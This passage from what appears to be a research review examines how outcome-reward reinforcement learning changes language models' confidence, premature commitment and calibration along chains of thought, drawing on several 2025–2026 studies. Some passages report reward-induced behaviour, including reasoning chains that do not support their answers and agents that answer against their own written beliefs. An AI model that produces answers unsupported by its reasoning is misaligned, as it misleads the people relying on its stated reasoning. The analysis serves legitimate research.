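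Other training did change Qwen3-14B's stated confidence. Xi and colleagues took chains the model had written, replaced each stated confidence with the probe's estimate, and fine-tuned the model on the edited text. The calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 0.178 to 0.031. In a version that began from the pretrained model, the error on three unfamiliar question sets was 0.113 with the replaced numbers and 0.522 without them, while accuracy was almost the same.

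### From a confident ending to drift along the chain

Most of these experiments measure confidence once per response, either at the end or averaged over the whole text. Higher confidence at the end does not by itself show drift along the chain. For example, confidence might rise from 0.6 to 0.85 along the chain before training. If training raises only the end, confidence might then rise from 0.6 to 0.98, which is more drift. If training raises every point, confidence might rise from 0.95 to 0.98, which is hardly any drift but is premature confidence. The outcome reward depends only on the final answer, not on where in the chain the model settles on it, so it doesn't predict which of these patterns training will produce.

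Drift could appear if early readings reflected the model's belief and late ones reflected its choice of answer. In the 1,000-question example, a judge might read a belief in A of 0.6 while the chain is still weighing the two answers, and 1 or 0 once it has chosen. If the model chooses A 60% of the time, the readings show no drift on average, as with lock-in onto a random first guess. If the reward has taught it to choose A every time, the average final reading would be 1, a predictable rise of 0.4, and lock-in with no expected direction would have become entrenchment.

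If this effect were strong, reasoning models should have steeper Martingale slopes than chat models, but in the imperfect comparison of DeepSeek R1 with V3, R1's slopes were smaller. Xi and colleagues did show that training can make the end of a chain disagree with the rest, using ConfTuner, a method that trains only the final confidence number. Among responses that also stated a confidence within the chain, the two numbers differed by more than 20 points in 28.0% of cases, compared with 0.5% for the original model. In a typical case, the confidence was about 60% in the chain and 20% at the end. A researcher who compared the two would find a sudden fall in confidence caused by the training, not by anything in the reasoning.

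RLCR would allow a more direct test. If drift comes from settling on an answer, a judge's estimate of an RLCR-trained model's confidence should still rise toward 1 as the model commits to A in its reasoning, while the confidence the model states at the same points should stay near 0.6. If the model mistakes its own text for evidence, and RLCR hasn't corrected that, both numbers should rise.

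## Confidence before and after reinforcement learning in matched models

Comparing the Martingale slopes of DeepSeek's R1 and V3 does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning on confidence, because the models differ in too many other ways. Several teams have come closer to isolating it by applying the same readout to one model before and after further training. Readouts and starting points varied between teams, and the results do not all agree.

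### One starting model and three kinds of training

Li and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three copies they had trained, one by imitation, one by reinforcement learning and one by distillation. The imitation copy learned from a stronger model. They trained the reinforcement-learning copy using GRPO with an outcome reward. The distillation copy wrote its own reasoning chains and learned to match the probabilities that the same stronger model would have given at each token.

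The researchers first read token confidence before any reasoning, at the first token of the response. They counted a problem as solved if the model's most common answer over many samples was right. The ranking score here compares solved problems with unsolved ones, and 0.5 again means guessing. They also read confidence after the chain. For this they sampled 256 chains per problem and compared a vote among all of them with a vote among the 10% that had the highest average confidence. These are averages over four sets of competition problems:

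| Model | Ranking score before reasoning | Accuracy, all chains vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Imitation | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The reinforcement-learning copy's score of 0.320 is worse than guessing. Given one problem it would solve and one it would not, it was more confident in its first token on the unsolved problem about two times in three. A few odd problems can't explain this, because the score was even lower, at 0.255, on MATH-500, where the copy failed about 84 of 500 problems. But the first token is usually part of a stock opening, and a model's confidence in its opening words need not track its confidence in the answer. Requiring the model to answer before it writes its chain of thought would test its belief more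 directly.

Li and colleagues then plotted average token confidence against position in the chain, separately for chains that reached right and wrong answers. In the imitation copy, the right chains had higher confidence almost throughout. In the reinforcement-learning copy, the two curves were nearly identical at first and separated quickly once the model had settled on an approach. In the distillation copy, the right chains had higher confidence early on, but the wrong chains gradually overtook them.

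A calibrated reasoner's curves would also separate if its questions varied in difficulty. Compared with such a reasoner, the reinforcement-learning copy did well after the opening and the distillation copy did badly. So the worst late drift came from training without a reward, although the stronger model had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1 and could have passed on that model's habits.

All three copies share a starting model and a set of problems, so the differences between their curves must come from training. It is less clear whether training created the drift, because Li and colleagues don't describe the starting model's curve.

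Only the reinforcement-learning copy gained more than a fraction of a point from filtering by confidence. Much of its gain came from AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 29.3% to 40.7%, or between three and four problems out of 30. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.7%, or about 17 problems. After reinforcement learning, token confidence was therefore useful for choosing which of the model's chains to trust on a given problem, although it was a poor guide to which problems the model could solve.

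Wang, Lou and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that GRPO made mathematics models steadily worse at ranking right responses to a question above wrong ones. They compared all pairs of responses, whereas the filter uses only the most confident tenth. Li and colleagues also gave the copy they trained with reinforcement learning a small bonus for varied output, which counteracts the saturation that an outcome reward encourages.

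### Forced answers and early commitment

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, measured confidence by cutting each reasoning chain at eleven evenly spaced points, sampling several forced answers at each, and recording the share that matched the model's final answer. They call a chain prematurely confident if the rank correlation between this share and position in the chain is below 0.4. The correlation is 1 if the share rises at every step. It does not depend on how high the share is, so a chain whose share rises steadily from 0.95 to 1 counts as gradual, not premature.

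They applied this to two 32-billion-parameter models, one instruction-tuned and one distilled from R1, and used OpenAI's o3-mini to look for logical flaws in the chains. On CommonsenseQA, prematurely confident chains had 0.47 flaws on average and gradual ones had 0.17. The difference was smaller on three harder question sets, and on one of these the gradual chains had more flaws at some thresholds. One CommonsenseQA question was what committing murder could prevent someone from doing. The model wrote that murder leads to jail and so does not prevent going there, but then chose "go to jail".

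Early commitment is not always a fault, since a model that already knows an easy answer would also give it from the start. But with the cutoff at 0.5, among CommonsenseQA chains that reached the right answer, 12.5% of the prematurely confident ones had a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the gradual ones.

To see how early commitment develops, Gai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the Countdown arithmetic puzzle with an outcome reward. Some versions of the model stopped reasoning and wrote only an equation. Asked to reach 406 from 261, 278, 194 and 229, one wrote 261 + 278 − 229 + 194, which is 504. When told to explain its thinking, such a version solved 59 of 100 problems, with 169 flaws in its chains. A version that had kept its long chains solved 98, with two flaws. GRPO's division by response length favours short correct answers, which may have contributed to the disappearance of the chains.

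The researchers conclude that outcome rewards amplify premature confidence. However, in the Countdown experiments they measured premature confidence differently, by counting forced answers that matched the correct answer instead of the model's own final answer. A chain that never finds a solution therefore has a flat curve at zero, which counts as prematurely confident. In the version that had stopped reasoning, 55 of 100 chains counted as prematurely confident, but 41 of the 100 ended in wrong answers, so many of the 55 may have been counted only because they failed.

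### A reward for gradual progress

Gai and colleagues then built this measure into the reward. They cut each chain at six points and estimated $c_k$, the chance that a forced answer after $k$% of the chain is correct. Their premature-confidence score is

$$S = 0.5c_0 + 0.3c_{20} + 0.1c_{40} - 0.1c_{60} - 0.3c_{80} - 0.5c_{100}$$

During training they multiplied $S$ by a small constant and subtracted the result from the response's GRPO advantage. If a chain's forced answers improve in equal steps from 0% to 100% correct, $S$ is −0.70, so the subtraction raises its advantage. $S$ is 0 if the forced answers are right 90% of the time throughout, or if they are always wrong.

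| Countdown problems | Accuracy, ordinary GRPO | Accuracy, new reward | Score, ordinary GRPO | Score, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 79.2% | 81.4% | −0.276 | −0.444 |
| Harder | 19.1% | 61.1% | −0.018 | −0.298 |

Since the signal is based on correct answers, a rising curve here means that the model would answer more accurately if it stopped at later points in its reasoning, as expected when the reasoning is correct. The reward therefore favours chains of reasoning that improve accuracy. It doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so these results don't show whether training reduced overconfidence.

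The score also depends on accuracy. On the harder problems, ordinary GRPO's score is near zero partly because its forced answers were rarely correct at any point. If wrong chains contribute nothing, the score per correct chain went from about −0.09 to −0.49 on the harder problems and from −0.35 to −0.55 on the easier ones. Accuracy hardly changed on the easier problems, so they give clearer evidence that the new reward changed when the model reached its answers.

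The large gain on the harder problems should be interpreted cautiously. The constant there was 0.01, so the new term could shift an advantage by at most 0.009, whereas the only correct response in a group of eight has an advantage of about +2.65. The term matters most when every response in a group is wrong, because it still gives some credit to a chain that reached the right answer and then moved to a wrong one.

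When the researchers removed this partial credit by applying the term only to correct responses, accuracy still rose by 24 points. That is surprisingly large for so small a change, and differences between training runs may account for some of it. In the paper's appendix, ordinary GRPO scores about 30% on the harder problems, not 19.1%.

### Reasoning utility and reasoning accessibility

Gai and colleagues attribute the level of premature confidence after training to two factors, reasoning utility and reasoning accessibility. Reasoning utility is how much accuracy a model gains by reasoning gradually instead of committing early. They estimated it by training one model with a reward for gradual reasoning chains and another with a reward for early commitment, then comparing their accuracy. Reasoning accessibility is how readily the model produces gradual chains before reward has changed it much.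 They estimated it from the premature-confidence score early in training.

The researchers compared two pairs of Countdown versions. In the pair with similar utility, the version with greater accessibility ended with less premature confidence. In the pair with similar accessibility, the same was true of the version with greater utility. The researchers argue that gradual chains are so rare on very hard problems that reward has little to reinforce, and the model settles into committing early. Two pairs of tasks are weak evidence for this argument. A model that fails at every checkpoint also scores near zero, so some of what looks like low accessibility on hard tasks may be low accuracy.

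Accessibility refers to a tendency the model has before reward shapes it, so it matters whether a model that has had only pretraining commits early. Gai and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, which they describe as base models "before any RL training", on chemistry questions. They found that larger models committed early more often.

Judging by their names, two of the three models had probably already been through post-training. The paper's training table for science questions lists Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B. Qwen's developers use the suffix "Base" for Qwen3 models that have had only pretraining, while those without it have also had the developers' post-training. If the chemistry test used the same three models, only Qwen3-4B-Base was purely pretrained. The result then shows early commitment before the researchers' own training, but not before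 all reinforcement learning. Larger models may also know more chemistry, and a model that can answer without a chain of thought will match its final answer from the start.

### Confidence estimators after reinforcement learning

Probes, and similar estimators that also read the chain, raise a new problem when researchers compare confidence before and after reinforcement learning, because training can change what the estimator reads. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation Under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift*, fitted several estimators on Qwen2.5-3B. They then applied them to the same model after Search-R1, a reinforcement-learning method that teaches a model to use a search engine while it reasons. These are the ranking scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions:

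| Estimator | What it uses | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCPS | Internal states under small disturbances | 0.745 | 0.491 |
| MICE, random forest | Predictions at intermediate layers | 0.773 | 0.559 |
| MICE, logistic regression | Predictions at intermediate layers | 0.741 | 0.567 |
| HTC | Structure of the whole search and reasoning process | 0.765 | 0.675 |
| DACA | Agreement with the pretrained model | 0.659 | 0.656 |
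| P(Sufficient) | Whether the information gathered is enough to answer | 0.627 | 0.689 |

CCPS fell to the level of guessing, while DACA barely changed and P(Sufficient) improved. To find the cause of the losses, Ren and colleagues gave both versions of the model the same search results, then kept only the questions to which both gave the same answer. The estimators still ranked the trained model's answers less accurately.

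Finally, they replaced the trained model's reasoning with the original model's. This recovered 44.5% and 51.9% of the remaining loss for the two versions of MICE, but only 11.1% for CCPS, so the changed text explains part of the failure. The rest may come from changes in how the trained model represents the same text internally. That would fit the researchers' plot of internal states, where the two models occupy visibly different regions.

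So a probe fitted before training can give misleading readings afterwards, even if the model's uncertainty has not changed. The problem seems to depend on the starting model. On four other question sets, CCPS scored below 0.5 for the trained Qwen2.5-3B but between 0.62 and 0.71 in repeat experiments with two instruction-tuned models.

Forced answers held up better as a predictor of correctness after reinforcement learning. Ren and colleagues stopped the model just before its final answer and sampled five short answers from that point. The more these agreed, the more likely the original answer was to be correct, both before and after reinforcement learning. Combining three measures of agreement gave ranking scores of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 in both cases. If the outcome reward had made the model give the same answer every time on every question, this score would have fallen to 0.5. Agreement could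 still have risen overall, since a ranking score doesn't depend on the general level of confidence.

### Evidence that reasoning models are better calibrated

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the main result against the idea that training for reasoning makes models overconfident. The study compared six reasoning models with chat models from the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters, on six question sets. Each model reasoned about the question, then about its confidence, and chose one of ten confidence levels from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models had better expected calibration error, Brier scores and ranking scores in 33 of 36 comparisons.

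On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had almost the same accuracy, but their calibration errors were 0.042 and 0.129, respectively. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the chat model, chose one of the top two confidence levels on more than 80% of questions. On NonambigQA, a harder factual set, the reasoning model's error rose to 0.195 and the chat model's to 0.297.

Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to reasoning models exploring alternatives and checking themselves. When the researchers interrupted chains of thought at successive points, the reasoning models became better calibrated as the chain went on, while the chat models showed no significant trend. Removing the exploratory passages worsened calibration. Chat models also improved when the prompt included examples of this kind of reasoning, so the benefit doesn't require reinforcement learning.

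Rechecking can be useful even when it doesn't change the answer. In one of the researchers' examples, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B correctly answered "Cleisthenes" every time they interrupted it. Its stated confidence rose when it recalled a supporting fact about him, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected Pericles.

The comparison has weaknesses as evidence about reinforcement learning. R1-Distill-Qwen learned its reasoning by imitation, and the models in each pair differ in more than one stage of training. Qwen3 should give the best-matched pair because it is a single model whose thinking mode users can switch off. But its published results with thinking match those of QwQ, a different model, to three decimal places on every question set. One of the two rows is probably a copying error, so the Qwen3 comparison is unreliable and the count of 33 may be slightly off.

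Other studies with long chains have mixed results. Guan, Chen and colleagues found less overconfidence on listing tasks, while Welch and colleagues found almost random ranking in a vision-language model. The studies that vary only reinforcement learning report less favourable results than Yoon and colleagues did. Ma and colleagues saw token confidence rise during GRPO, and *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that a model was miscalibrated both before and after training with an outcome reward. Supervised training aimed at calibration lowered the expected calibration error from 0.344 to 0.142 on familiar kinds of question and from 0.469 to 0.255 on others.

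These findings are compatible if the content of the reasoning chain matters more than the reward. Yoon and colleagues studied models that had learned to consider alternatives at length, which can give them evidence about their answers. Ma and colleagues trained a model with its thinking phase switched off, so reward could make its answers more certain without adding much self-checking.

### Whether the two explanations compete

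Reward can strengthen only what a model already does at least occasionally. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) sampled many responses from its starting models and recorded the probability of each final decision. The models didn't produce a range of confidence levels, so an outcome reward had no well-calibrated responses to favour. GRPO improved accuracy more than supervised training did but left the models overconfident.

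The policy gradient formula used earlier for reflection phrases, $\pi(1-\pi)(q_1-q_0)$, makes this argument precise. Here $\pi$ is the probability that a model reasons gradually instead of committing early, and $q_1$ and $q_0$ are its chances of success in the two cases.

The difference $q_1-q_0$ corresponds to reasoning utility, and $\pi(1-\pi)$ corresponds to accessibility while gradual chains are rare. If gradual reasoning raises the chance of success from 20% to 60%, the push toward it is 0.1 when the model reasons gradually half the time, but only about 0.008 when it does so 2% of the time. At 2%, about 85% of groups of eight responses contain no gradual chain, so in those groups GRPO cannot compare gradual chains with early commitments.

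The two explanations may therefore describe different stages of one process. Pretraining could make a model tend to write in support of its first guess, as lock-in assumes, and an outcome reward could leave that tendency in place because the alternative is too rare. In that case, it would be misleading to attribute the drift to reinforcement learning alone, but changing the reward could still reduce it. The new Countdown reward shows that a different reward can reduce early commitment. It doesn't show where that commitment came from, since a reward can remove a habit learned in pretraining.

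The explanations do differ on whether reward makes the habit worse. Sun, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Thoughts with Answers*, report related evidence from models that locate objects in images. After reinforcement learning that scored only the location, 15.8% of the boxes the model newly got right came with reasoning about a different object, 2.4 times the rate before training. They call this "thinking drift", but it is a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer, not a change in confidence. The newly correct boxes are probably harder than average, so the rates are not fully comparable. The result still suggests that an outcome reward can produce more reasoning chains that don't support their answers.

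*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) helps to separate early answers encouraged by the reward from those caused by flawed inference. Its agents write down which answers they still consider possible as they gather evidence. An outcome reward encourages answering too soon because it gives full credit to a lucky guess, even if the agent has several possibilities left. But on some tasks the base agent had already narrowed its list to one answer in 38% to 72% of the cases where it answered early. In those cases the agent acted on what it had written, and the error was in how it handled the evidence.

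### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The most direct experiment would measure drift at successive stages of one model's training, starting with the purely pretrained model and using the same questions, chain lengths and confidence readout at every stage. Unjustified drift in the pretrained model would favour flawed inference as the explanation, while drift that began only with reinforcement learning would favour reinforcement learning.

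No team has run this full series. Ren and colleagues compared a model before and after reinforcement learning, but they measured how well confidence ranked answers, not how it changed along the chain. Li and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned model. Gai and colleagues came closer with Countdown because they used Qwen2.5-3B, a name that, unlike the Qwen3 names, refers to a purely pretrained model. However, they tracked whether forced answers were correct, not how confident the model was.

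A second experiment would have one model read another's chain. Suppose a model's overconfidence gap when reading its own chain is 0.10 before reinforcement learning and 0.25 afterwards. If the earlier version has a gap of 0.22 when it reads the later version's chain, then most of the increase comes from the text, and the model was already prone to overconfidence on such text before training. If the earlier version's gap stayed at 0.10, training would have changed how the model responds to text, and the inference explanation would become less likely.

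*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) measured accuracy in this kind of exchange, using three successive versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. The versions were taken after supervised fine-tuning, after training on preferred and rejected replies, and after reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. Each version wrote chains of thought for addition problems, then answered from the others' chains. Given the same chain, the three versions were about equally accurate. Chains from the final version made all three more accurate, so reinforcement learning seems to have changed what the model wrote more than how well it used what it read.

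Statements about carrying a digit mattered more to the two later versions than to the first, however. Dalton found this by blocking the model's attention to individual passages and measuring how much its later predictions changed. He did not test a purely pretrained model, and addition gives a model little opportunity to reason its way into a wrong belief. Ren and colleagues' replacement of the reasoning is the closest equivalent for confidence, but it measured an estimator's ranking instead of the model's own confidence.

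A third experiment would change the reward while keeping the chain length fixed. Damani and colleagues came close to this with their calibration reward. Even without its discussion of uncertainty, their model was much better calibrated than the one trained with the ordinary outcome reward. The two models used nearly the same number of tokens, so length can't explain the difference. Damani and colleagues measured confidence only after the answer, so the reward might have corrected the final confidence score without changing how confidence moved along the chain.

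Researchers could extend the test by interrupting both models at the same token counts and asking for an answer and a confidence. If the two models' confidence rose equally and differed only at the last reading, the calibration reward would have changed only the final report. A smaller rise throughout the chain in the model trained with that reward would be evidence that reward can change the drift itself. Repeating the measurements with each model reading the other's chains would show how much of that change came from the text of the chains.
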